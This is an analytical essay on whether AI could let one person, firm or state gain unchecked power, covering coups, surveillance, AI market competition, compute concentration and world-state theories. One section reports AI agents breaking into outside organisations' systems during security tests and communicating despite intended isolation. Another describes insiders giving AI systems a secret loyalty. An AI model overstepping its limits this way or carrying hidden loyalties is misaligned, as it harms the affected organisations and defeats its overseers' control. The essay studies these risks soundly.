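Rulers have always depended on people who could refuse their orders. The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1741 that a tyrant might drive harmless subjects like animals, but had to lead his own guards through their opinions. In August 1991, when Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the government removed him and other units crushed the protests.

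*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes how AI could remove this check. A ruler needs soldiers to supply force, officials to carry out policy, and workers to produce what the state taxes, so power is spread across society. Once AI systems can do their jobs, the ruler can replace these people with systems loyal to one person.

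Davidson and his colleagues see three ways a small group could exploit this. A head of state or a company's leader could openly deploy AI that obeys them and disregards the law. Someone at an AI developer could give its systems a secret loyalty, which the systems might then pass on to the successors they help build. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

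Open replacement fits ordinary growth best because it can begin without any bad intention. A ministry might buy AI to process benefit claims just to save money. But the clerks it replaces might have leaked an unlawful order or refused to carry it out, so an official who later wants to abuse the system will need fewer accomplices.

The fewer people an order depends on, the more likely it is that all of them will obey. Suppose, for illustration, that an unlawful order needs ten commanders, and each would obey with a probability of 0.8. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If automation leaves only two, the chance is 64 per cent. In reality the decisions aren't independent, because one commander's refusal encourages others to refuse, but automation also leaves fewer commanders who might refuse first.

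Automation would have to advance very far before a ruler could do without other people. People are needed to repair robots and to run the power stations and chip factories that AI depends on. Until machines can do nearly all of this work, some of the remaining workers may gain leverage because they are harder to replace. AI systems could also refuse some orders themselves. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train these systems not to assist with coups. Developers would then largely hold the power to refuse, and Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department suggests how a government might respond when they use it.

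### Surveillance and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI already helps a government control people comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They matched 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts. In the quarter after an episode, local governments bought more facial-recognition AI and high-resolution cameras.

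It is harder to show that buying facial recognition reduced protests, because governments buy the most where they expect unrest. Some weather makes protests more likely, so Beraja and his colleagues compared the size of this effect in different places. It was smaller where the local government had already bought more facial recognition.

They also found that companies that won such contracts produced about 49 per cent more software products over the following two years, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Unrest thus led to government purchases, made through ordinary contracts, that reduced later unrest and improved the technology.

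The 49 per cent figure measures the companies' output, not the number of protests the cameras prevented, which the economists could not measure directly. Their record of unrest comes from news reports, so better censorship in places with heavier surveillance could explain some of the apparent effect. Facial recognition only helps the police work out whom to look for, and human officers still make the arrests. In November 2022, after the period studied, people in many Chinese cities protested against pandemic controls despite years of investment in cameras. The government dropped most of the controls within weeks, although the police traced and detained some of the protesters.

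### A ruler misled by his own data

Autocrats have long struggled to find out what is happening in their own countries, since officials report success and citizens hide their opinions. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI may worsen this problem rather than solve it, because it learns from data that the same officials and citizens produce.

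Two districts may have equal crime, but if the police distrust the people in one and send twice as many patrols there, they will record about twice as much crime there. An AI trained on these records would recommend still more patrols, and the next year's figures would seem to confirm its recommendation. Democracies make such mistakes too, but journalists, courts and voters have a chance to correct them. In an autocracy, the people who could point out the error have good reason to keep quiet.

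The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument with Chinese censorship data in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. He found that AI censored less accurately after more censorship and repression, because people had already stopped writing what it needed to learn from. Its accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people suddenly said what they thought. Data from freer countries improved its performance, but a single world authority would have no freer country to get such data from.

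Newer AI may give rulers better information than these arguments assume. People tell AI assistants about debts, illnesses and political doubts that they would hide from an official. A government that could read those conversations would learn far more than it could from any survey, at least until people realised and stopped confiding. Bad information wouldn't necessarily weaken a ruler, either. Farrell, Newman and Wallace thought AI could make dictators more dangerous by making them more confident in false beliefs.

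### Messages a ruler cannot read

Cryptography keeps some information unreadable to a ruler, however much computing power the ruler has. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and the recipient's devices have the keys to a message, so the company that carries it cannot read it. A 128-bit key, a common length, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion values every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, and each extra bit would double the time.

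Governments usually get around encryption by seizing phones, putting spyware on them, banning apps or ordering companies to change their software. China blocks the messaging service Signal. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption for cloud backups to new British users, after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access. AI that is good at finding flaws in software will make phones easier to break into, though it will also help companies fix those flaws.

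Encryption works best for people who control their own devices, but Apple and Google supply the operating systems for nearly all smartphones. Encryption also can't hide a face from a camera, and it often doesn't hide who is talking to whom. Although it can help people organise a strike or a protest, it can't stop an armed robot from breaking one up.

### AI that exceeds its instructions

A ruler who replaced soldiers and officials with AI would need it to obey. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense requires a way to choose and change goals, a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting, enough different responses to deal with obstacles, and subordinates whose goals are close enough to those of the person in charge. AI could greatly improve a ruler's ability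 to observe and respond, but it is much less certain that it would be a better subordinate than a human official.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into the systems of outside organisations during security tests. In one case hundreds of agents took part and communicated with one another, although their developer had meant to keep them apart. Mistakes in the set-up of some tests were partly to blame. Even so, two leading developers failed to keep their own agents within the intended limits.

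AI agents running a government would have far more opportunities to go wrong. If a million agents each made 1,000 decisions a day, and only one decision in a million seriously breached instructions, there would be 1,000 serious breaches every day. Human officials also disobey and make mistakes, but rarely all in the same way. Copies of one model share its flaws, so one unexpected situation could mislead all of them at once. A cautious ruler would keep people in place to check the machines, and those people could refuse orders.

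Unreliable AI is still poor protection against tyranny. An agent that ignores its limits to finish a task hasn't refused to do harm, and it might pursue a ruler's enemies more ruthlessly than he intended. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, so a failed attempt at central rule by AI could leave everyone worse off. Developers are also working hard to fix this unreliability, since no bank or hospital wants an agent that exceeds its instructions. The more reliably AI obeys ordinary customers, the more useful it will be to a ruler, unless developers also train it to refuse some orders.

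## Whether one AI developer could leave its rivals behind

The fourth premise is that the few remaining controllers become one. The argument needs this premise because even perfectly obedient AI would not make anyone supreme if several rivals had it too. Companies could merge, or one AI developer could get so far ahead that the others no longer mattered.

### The natural-monopoly argument

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. Railways are the classic example. Laying track is expensive and carrying one more passenger is cheap, so a second line beside the first mostly wastes money. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued that AI may have the same structure. Goldstein and Salib (2026) summarise this argument and try to refute it in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*.

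The case starts with the cost of training. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, but answering one more question costs very little. If training costs F and each answer costs c, one company can give Q answers for F + cQ. Two companies that share the customers spend 2F + cQ, because each trains its own model, so a single company is cheaper by F however many answers people want.

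User data could add to the leader's advantage. Conversations give a developer more material to train on, so a popular model improves and attracts more users, who provide more data. Unlike a social network's network effect, this would work even if the users never contacted one another.

Goldstein and Salib treat the work of the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra as broadly similar. They point out that all these analyses came before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap models and before developers began to rely on a new method for training "reasoning" models.

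### Training costs and the size of the market

Training costs keep rivals out only if they are high compared with what customers will pay. Goldstein and Salib use rough figures for OpenAI: $1 billion to train a model like GPT-5, $5 billion to run it for hundreds of millions of users, and more than $10 billion in revenue. On those figures, one company would spend $6 billion to serve everyone, while two that split the customers would spend $7 billion between them, or 17 per cent more. One supplier is still cheaper, so the market arguably still meets the definition of a natural monopoly. But a rival could overcome that disadvantage with a product that is somewhat better or just different. Some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, for example, and many might pay for both.

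The $1 billion covers only training, and developers also spend heavily on other research. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If spending followed the same pattern, a company that spent $5 billion on serving users would spend another $5 billion on research, for a total of $10 billion. Two companies that split those users, but each did all its own research, would spend $15 billion between them, which is 50 per cent more. That is a serious handicap for the second company, and it makes this the weakest part of Goldstein and Salib's reply.

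### What it costs to catch up

Their better argument is that a rival can copy instead, becoming a fast follower that matches the leading model some months later at much lower cost.

Part of the saving comes from waiting. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that better methods halve the cost of training every eight months. At that rate, a model of the same quality would cost 59 per cent of the original amount after six months, 35 per cent after a year and 12.5 per cent after two years. Waiting therefore saves a lot over two years but not over six months, although Goldstein and Salib claim that matching the best model is cheap after only six months.

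DeepSeek beat this trend. Its V3 model, released 21 months after GPT-4, was trained for just over $5 million. Halving every eight months would have brought the cost of matching GPT-4 down to about $16 million by then, and V3 was far better than GPT-4. Critics objected that the $5 million leaves out the research that made the cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that the usual figure for GPT-4 leaves out OpenAI's research too, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did for about the same price.

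The rest of the argument depends on diminishing returns. A model's performance rises only as a small power of the computing used to train it. If the exponent were 0.1, for illustration, doubling performance would take 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much computing. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing would reach 0.1^0.1, or 79 per cent, of its performance. A developer would therefore have to spend vastly more than its rivals to pull far ahead, and they could stay close behind on a much smaller budget.

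Data from Epoch AI are consistent with this. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released less than six months later, scores 148. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computing as training GPT-5, though it marks its GPT-5 figure as speculative.

Goldstein and Salib also give examples of newcomers succeeding. In 2017 Google had the money and the computers, and its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook Google. Prices also fell, with OpenAI charging $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) for its o3 model and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5.

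### Why user data may matter less

Until late 2024, developers improved models mainly by training them on more human-written text. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In mathematics, for example, a computer can check the answers, so the developer needs good problems and reliable checks much more than it needs customers.

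More user data can even make a model worse. In 2025 OpenAI found that one version of its GPT-4o model had become sycophantic. Goldstein and Salib take this as a sign that training too much on users' preferences makes a model less useful.

They admit that user data could become important again as developers move to tasks that are hard to simulate. Their example is an AI electrician, which might have to learn by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands. They doubt that this would favour the company with the most customers, since a developer could pay people to take part. That seems right for a single trade but is less convincing for thousands of different office jobs. A developer whose agents already work in many companies could see which tasks they fail at without paying anyone. Such access could also be valuable if, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue, AI can learn local know-how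 from records of people's work.

### How far behind the followers are

The lag behind the leading AI developers is easiest to measure for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and 28 May 2026. The average was three months from 2023 to October 2025, so the gap has grown slightly.

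Four months is a low estimate of how far open models trail the leading one. For each day, Epoch looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the best open one. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the gap is six months. The difference in scores was 8 points, and the leading score has been rising by about 14 points a year, which suggests a gap of about seven months. In Epoch's later table, the open model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, scores slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released seven months earlier.

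The true gap may be even larger, because developers can tune a model to do well on published tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because the outside companies that run open models for testers don't always run them well.

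Customers still mostly choose closed models, which account for about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue, according to research cited in Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). Closed models earn about six times as much as open ones for the same amount of use. Brookings blames lock-in, saying that developers build applications around one company's interface and then find it expensive to leave. But customers may also be paying for better results.

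That could be changing. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model in 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

How much a follower protects against the leader's power depends on the task. A company that wants its invoices translated can use last winter's best model, so followers keep prices down for such work, as Goldstein and Salib expect. But where people use AI against one another, even a short lead can give power to whoever holds it. A bank under attack, for example, needs to find the flaws in its software before the attackers do, and a model that finds them four months later may be useless.

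Companies that compete on price can still be very large. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which four AI companies together account for about 6 per cent of the world's economic activity. Each has revenue of $10 trillion but a profit margin of only 1 per cent, because followers have driven prices down to costs. Goldstein and Salib still consider these companies "immensely powerful".

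### Who owns the computing power

Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out chips, cloud computing and companies that own several layers of the AI supply chain. They accept that chips and cloud computing are more concentrated than AI models, and make no firm prediction about them. This is a large omission, because cheap training methods are little use to a developer that is trying to catch up but can't get chips.

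Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google had about a quarter, equivalent to 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta had roughly a tenth. Subtracting Meta's share from the 71 per cent leaves at most about 61 per cent for Amazon, Google and Microsoft together, which is less than the two-thirds that Stead and Hobbs attributed to them.

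The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them to develop models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power, while Google and Meta use much of theirs to serve cloud customers or to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Epoch AI therefore estimates separately how much computing power the five largest developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | Computing power used (thousands of H100 equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
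|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 |

OpenAI probably had the most computing of the five developers, but less than three times as much as the one with the least. If performance rises with computing to the power of 0.1, an illustrative figure, three times as much computing would improve performance by only about 12 per cent.

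The owners also rent chips to their competitors. Google supplies Anthropic while developing its own Gemini models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre and part of another from xAI, which develops the rival model Grok, for up to $15 billion a year. These owners evidently would rather collect rent than hold their rivals back. They could stop renting to rivals when the contracts end, much as OpenAI threatened to stop supplying Cursor, but a developer with several suppliers would be hard to cut off.

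Chinese developers are the best test of whether concentrated ownership of computing power stops followers from keeping up. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. Yet DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, the developer of GLM, have stayed within months of the leaders.

Computing power could become more concentrated among a few developers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the AI computing power in operation. Epoch's Frontier labs article gives a simple illustration starting from 20 per cent. If the two companies' computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year, reaching 40 per cent in two and a half years and passing 80 per cent within five. They could then grow only as fast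 as factories made new chips, and smaller developers might struggle to find chips to rent. Rental prices for AI chips had already risen by about 30 per cent in 2026.

Even that illustration ends with two companies rather than one. Developers with few chips keep catching up, so concentrated ownership doesn't defeat the argument about followers. But it weakens Goldstein and Salib's point about successful newcomers, because OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier with money and computing power from larger companies, and the next newcomer would probably need the same help.

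### Seventeen changes at the top

The top AI model now keeps its lead for less time than it did in 2023, which suggests that no developer is pulling away. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

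These figures are for individual models, so the leading model can change while the same company stays ahead. On the scores in Epoch AI's table, four OpenAI models took the lead in turn: GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex in February, GPT-5.4 Pro in March and GPT-5.5 Pro in April. OpenAI was therefore ahead for about half a year.

OpenAI's lead was very narrow, though. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex and scored 0.3 points less, and in June Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro. Each score is uncertain by several points. Epoch AI's May table showed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leading for two weeks in February and March, but under the scores Epoch later recalculated, it never led. Several of the 17 changes may be noise. Three or four companies seem to have been roughly level, which is even stronger evidence against a runaway leader.

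Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in February 2026 that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI, which had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". He also saw "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading the companies, according to Gupta's report for the newspaper Mint. One would expect this randomness from Arthur's models of competing technologies, in which luck matters most at the start. However, Amodei was talking about a few companies and people, and nothing he described would reduce them to one.

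Investment could bring the few leading AI developers closer together without a merger. Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power and has invested in OpenAI. Goldstein and Salib note that the large technology companies don't own or control these developers outright, and that Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they cooperate. Still, an investor with a stake in two rivals has less reason to want one to destroy the other.

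### If AI speeds up AI research

Goldstein and Salib treat AI as a product that companies sell. But AI can also help with AI research, and a developer whose models speed up its own work might turn a short lead into a decisive one.

Suppose we measure capability by how much useful research a developer's AI can do in a day. If capability doubles every D months, a developer that is L months ahead can do 2^(L/D) times as much as its follower. A developer with a four-month lead can do twice as much if capability doubles every four months, four times as much if it doubles every two, and 16 times as much if it doubles monthly. If the doubling time shortens, a follower that stays four months behind can therefore still fall much further behind in capability.

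AI capability will double faster and faster only if better AI speeds up research more than research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of capability makes research twice as fast, but the next doubling needs r times as much work as the last. Each doubling then takes r/2 times as long as the one before.

If r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes four months, the next three take 3, 2.25 and about 1.7 months. After 14 months the leader will have completed seven doublings and a follower four months behind on the same path will have completed three, so the leader will be ahead by a factor of 16. If r is 3, the doublings take 4, 6 and 9 months, and a four-month lead matters less and less. Nobody knows the value of r, and it could change as the easier discoveries run out.

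Experiments are another limit, because they need chips as well as ideas. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's computing power for research in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than the final training of its models. If experiments take half of a project's time and AI makes the other half ten times faster, the whole project gets only 1.8 times faster, and even infinitely fast AI researchers could only double the pace. A developer with excellent AI researchers would soon need chips most, and would have to get many of them from companies with rival models.

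Public evidence from 2026 does not show AI speeding up AI research enough to separate one developer from the rest. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training had improved by 6 points a year, so the faster pace began with a new training method. If AI were strongly accelerating its own development, the yearly gains should have started to grow.

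A straight line is only weak evidence against feedback, though. AI may already be speeding up research while the remaining problems get harder, and the two effects could roughly cancel out. A point on the index also doesn't represent a fixed amount of research ability. Ten more points might separate a useful assistant from a system that can run a laboratory by itself.

Learning from experience is one ability that such a system would need. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little sign that models improved with practice when they played a complicated board game repeatedly. The newsletter also reported that the best model scored 56 per cent on a test in which AI has weeks to rebuild existing programs from scratch on its own. Such rebuilding is easier to check than research, but it does require long stretches of independent work.

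A developer that left its rivals behind in this way would do so through a sudden jump rather than ordinary growth. Outsiders might get little warning, because the developer could use its best model for research before selling it.

### Models that only the developer can use

Public rankings compare only the models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that leading developers don't always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons, so its four-month estimate may be too short. If a developer uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, and rivals match it four months after release, they are seven months behind. With a doubling time of four months, the longer lag raises the leader's advantage from a factor of 2 to about 3.4. With monthly doublings, the advantage rises from a factor of 16 to 128.

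Claude Mythos Preview is an example of limited release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model could find software flaws by itself, and that selected partners were already using it to fix them before the public had access. Epoch AI reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before the model's release. Many people benefit when companies repair widely used software, but Anthropic decided who could use the model first.

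A developer that withholds a model also earns less, which leaves it less money for chips, and competitors can sell their own models to the customers it turns away. The effect on the gap depends mostly on whether the developer keeps using the model for research. Its private lead can grow if it uses the model to help develop the next one, but if it stops research use as well, its rivals get time to catch up.

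## Whether rival states and firms would come under one authority

A company that outpaced every other AI developer would still be subject to a government, and that government would have rivals. A government can merge or take over companies in its own country, but it can't do the same abroad. In 2018 the American chip designer Qualcomm gave up a $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP because China's regulators hadn't approved it, although most other regulators had. The last few controllers can therefore become one only if states also come under one authority or one state can overrule the rest.

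### From bands to states

Bostrom's main evidence that a single authority, or singleton, will form is historical. People lived first in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and more recently they have added regional alliances and international organisations. If this trend continues, it leads to a singleton. Bostrom thinks one is more likely than not to form, but he calls the matter an open question. He expects surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI to help one form, and thinks cryptography could hinder the kinds that need strong central control.

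The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated in 1978 that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. It now has about 195, which means the number has fallen by about 23 per cent per century on average. At that rate, it would take another 2,000 years to reach one. But the number has risen recently. The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up.

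The later steps in Bostrom's sequence also differ from the earlier ones. The United Nations can't tax or police France the way a nation state taxes and polices its cities. Many of the earlier mergers were also conquests, and conquering a country with nuclear weapons is much harder.

### Wendt's five stages

The political scientist Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, makes a much stronger claim. By a world state he means a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He guesses that one will emerge within 100 to 200 years, though he puts a question mark after the figure and says that nothing in his argument depends on it. (Wendt's draft of January 2003 said 100.)

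Two forces drive the process. One is that war between equals grows more destructive, because states that distrust one another look for better weapons and their rivals copy whatever works. The other is what the philosopher Hegel called the struggle for recognition. People want others to accept that they have rights, both as individuals and as members of a nation, and will sometimes die for it.

Wendt thinks that destructive weapons alone would not be enough. Nuclear states can deter one another, so they may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. Even if every state would be safer under a common power, none may trust the others enough to create it. He therefore needs the struggle for recognition to change what states want, which it does in five stages:

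1. *A system of states.* States accept no limits on how they treat one another. The strong conquer the weak, and equals fight until they are exhausted and agree to recognise each other.
2. *A society of states.* States respect each other's right to exist but still fight limited wars. These become more expensive, and citizens object to dying in them.
3. *World society.* States settle their disputes peacefully. But if one turns aggressive, the others have no duty to help its victim.
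4. *Collective security.* All states defend any state under attack. They do so voluntarily, however, and any of them can leave and rearm.
5. *The world state.* A common authority can enforce everyone's rights, and no state may decide by itself to use force.

Wendt calls the move from the fourth stage to the fifth the most difficult step in his argument. He argues that rights aren't secure if they depend on a stronger state's goodwill, so individuals and small states will keep demanding enforceable ones. Great powers have the most to lose from agreeing. But as destructive weapons spread, smaller states and groups will be able to threaten even great powers. Wendt expects rational great powers to accept binding law rather than face a growing number of dangerous enemies.

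Great powers can instead try to stop the weapons from spreading, deter the states that get them, or make concessions to the most dangerous ones. The United States and Russia have done all three for decades without putting their own armies under anyone else's command.

Wendt's world state could also be quite modest. Countries could keep their own armies, as long as a common authority decided when to use them. In a later talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) suggests that taxation, education and culture could remain national matters. Bostrom's singleton must have effective control over matters such as taxation, so Wendt's prediction could come true without producing one. Wendt's world state also would not come mainly from commerce. He deliberately left economic forces out of the 2003 argument, assuming that they too point towards a world state.

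### Whether the process has to finish

In the 2015 talk, Wendt cites the falling number of states, the growth of the European Union and the use of United Nations authorisation for wars, but says that these "do not constitute an argument about inevitability". Because trends can stop, he needs a mechanism that keeps working until it reaches its end. He models it on the growth of an animal, such as a puppy, which will become a dog without trying to unless disease or death interrupts it.

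We know how puppies develop because we have seen many of them grow up, but there is only one world system, and nobody has seen it finish developing. Wendt admits that this is a hard problem and proposes studying the history of existing states and using computer simulations. But his theory can account for almost any setback. If the Axis powers had won the Second World War, he argues, the conquered peoples would have either revolted, restarting the process, or gained recognition, completing it. He also counts the new states of the twentieth century in his favour, since nations have to be free before they can willingly join something larger. The number of states can't be used to test the theory if both a fall and a rise count as support.

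In *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney agrees with Wendt that modern weapons give states a reason to unite. But according to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), Deudney thinks states may well choose not to unite, even though this will sooner or later lead to a nuclear war. Such a war could permanently end any movement toward a common government.

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that Wendt leaves no room for human choice. Both belong to the constructivist school of international relations, which holds that people make institutions such as sovereignty and can change them. Shannon argues that, for a constructivist, a world state is possible but nothing is inevitable, and history can move backwards as well as forwards.

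In his reply, published with the critique as Shannon and Wendt (2005), Wendt says that thinking about history's end point makes people aware of how their daily actions help or delay it, gives them hope of a world state, and encourages them to believe that whole societies can decide their own fate. These may be good reasons to want people to believe the theory, but they aren't evidence that it is true. And if societies can decide their own fate, they could presumably decide against a world state.

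Wendt had a better answer in the original article, where he said that people can affect how and how quickly a world state forms, but not whether it forms. However, governments that see a world state coming can organise to prevent it. By 2015 Wendt had moved some way towards Shannon. He still called a world state inevitable, but he now thought the moral case for one was an essential part of explaining why it would happen.

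The political scientist Dillon Stone Tatum raises another objection in *The Paradox of Path Dependence*, published by E-International Relations. Wendt relies on positive feedback, in which each step makes the next one easier. Tatum points out that a random event can change where such a process leads, so we can explain the result afterwards but not predict it.

This objection only partly succeeds. In Arthur's urn, when managers follow the majority, nobody can predict which technology will win, but one of them certainly will. Wendt could likewise say that chance decides when a world state comes and who leads it, but not whether it comes. To refute him, a critic has to show that the world could also settle into a different stable condition. The urn does so when managers deliberately choose the minority technology, which leads to an even split.

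### How often one state won

States act much like those managers when they join the weaker side against the stronger one. Many theorists of international relations have expected this balance of power to keep any state from dominating the rest. If one becomes too strong, the others should combine against it, since each could lose its independence. The usual example is Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler.

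In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth and colleagues checked whether the theory holds outside modern Europe. They studied eight state systems that together cover more than 2,000 years, including the ancient Near East, India, China and the Mediterranean in Roman times. They found no general tendency towards balance. Domination by one state was about as common as a balance among several.

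Balancing can fail, as it did in ancient China. In the third century BC seven large states competed there, and Qin was the most powerful. The other six had good reason to unite against it and sometimes did. But each preferred to let the others do the fighting, and Qin offered them separate deals, bribed their ministers and attacked them one at a time. Between 230 and 221 BC it conquered all six.

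These were all regional systems, and no state has ever dominated the whole world. The study is therefore good evidence that balancing is unreliable, but weaker evidence that world hegemony is likely. It also raises the question of what kept power divided in systems where balancing failed.

### Distance, weak administration and outsiders

Wohlforth and his colleagues give two main reasons why rival states did not always come under one authority. Many conquerors couldn't administer what they had conquered, so their empires stopped growing or fell apart. Many groups of rival states also had other powers beyond their borders, so a state that dominated all its neighbours would then meet one of them, as the Greek cities met Macedon and later Rome.

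Europe after Rome supports the first answer. Rome had ruled most of Europe's people, and no state has done so for long since. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that this division had deep causes. Kings after Rome lost the ability to raise taxes and large armies from the centre, and had to share power with nobles, cities and the Church. Mountains and seas divided the continent, and most of it lay far from the grasslands whose mounted armies repeatedly pushed China's rulers to build large states. Charlemagne reunited much of western Europe around 800, but in 843 his empire was divided by his own grandsons, not by a rival coalition.

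Distance weakened rulers even when nobody opposed them openly. A Spanish king who sent an order to Manila in 1600 could wait two years or more for an answer. His officials in the Americas often answered orders they thought unwise with the formula "I obey but do not carry out".

Digital systems have removed much of this limit. A signal in an optical fibre can travel halfway round the Earth in about a tenth of a second. But an order still needs people willing to carry it out. The United States could watch Afghanistan by satellite and drone for twenty years, yet the government it supported there collapsed within days in August 2021, when its soldiers stopped fighting. AI would remove that need only if it also replaced the soldiers and officials, which is much harder than sending messages quickly.

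The protection from outsiders has already gone, because the state system now covers the whole planet. Nuclear weapons provide a new protection. Russia, China and the United States could each destroy any attacker even while losing a war, which none of the states Qin conquered could have done. This protection would weaken if AI helped one of the three to track the others' submarines and mobile missiles, or to intercept nearly everything they fired. No country is known to be able to do either today.

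### Separate Internets and separate chips

Several large states have gained control over what happens online, whereas they should be losing it if the Internet were drawing them under one authority. China runs a national firewall and since 2017 has required operators of critical infrastructure to store personal data inside the country. Russia blocked LinkedIn in 2016 because it kept Russians' data abroad. India banned the video app TikTok in 2020, and in 2024 the United States passed a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell the American business or see it banned.

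The technology behind AI is dividing too. Since October 2022 the American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. China has responded by subsidizing its own chip industry and, in 2025, by discouraging its companies from buying the chips Nvidia designed to comply with the American rules. The separation is far from complete. Chinese developers still want Nvidia's chips, and American manufacturers need Chinese rare earths, which Beijing threatened to withhold in October 2025. Because each country can withhold supplies the other needs, neither can easily use that power to command the other.

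All these countries still exchange traffic through the same protocols and mostly use the same root of the domain name system, but they are dividing control over content, data and equipment. That control matters more to the question of authority than the ability to exchange messages.

National controls are a serious obstacle to a world authority, but they don't protect the people living under them. They make it easier for each government to rule its own part of the Internet, which makes a few large authorities more likely. They could also help a conqueror, because an invader who captured a country with a national firewall would take over working controls instead of having to deal with thousands of independent networks.

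The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have at least begun to talk. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November. Washington called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A channel like this can make rivalry safer without ending it. The United States and the Soviet Union had a hotline from 1963 and remained rivals for nearly thirty more years.

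### Sabotage

A government that expected a rival to dominate the world through AI might try to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage any such attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

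"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a state first spying on its rival's AI projects. The state could then secretly sabotage the training of a dangerous model, launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the building. Since every leading state could do this to the others, none could expect to get far ahead without interference, and all would have a reason to negotiate. Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf showed that such sites are exposed to attack.

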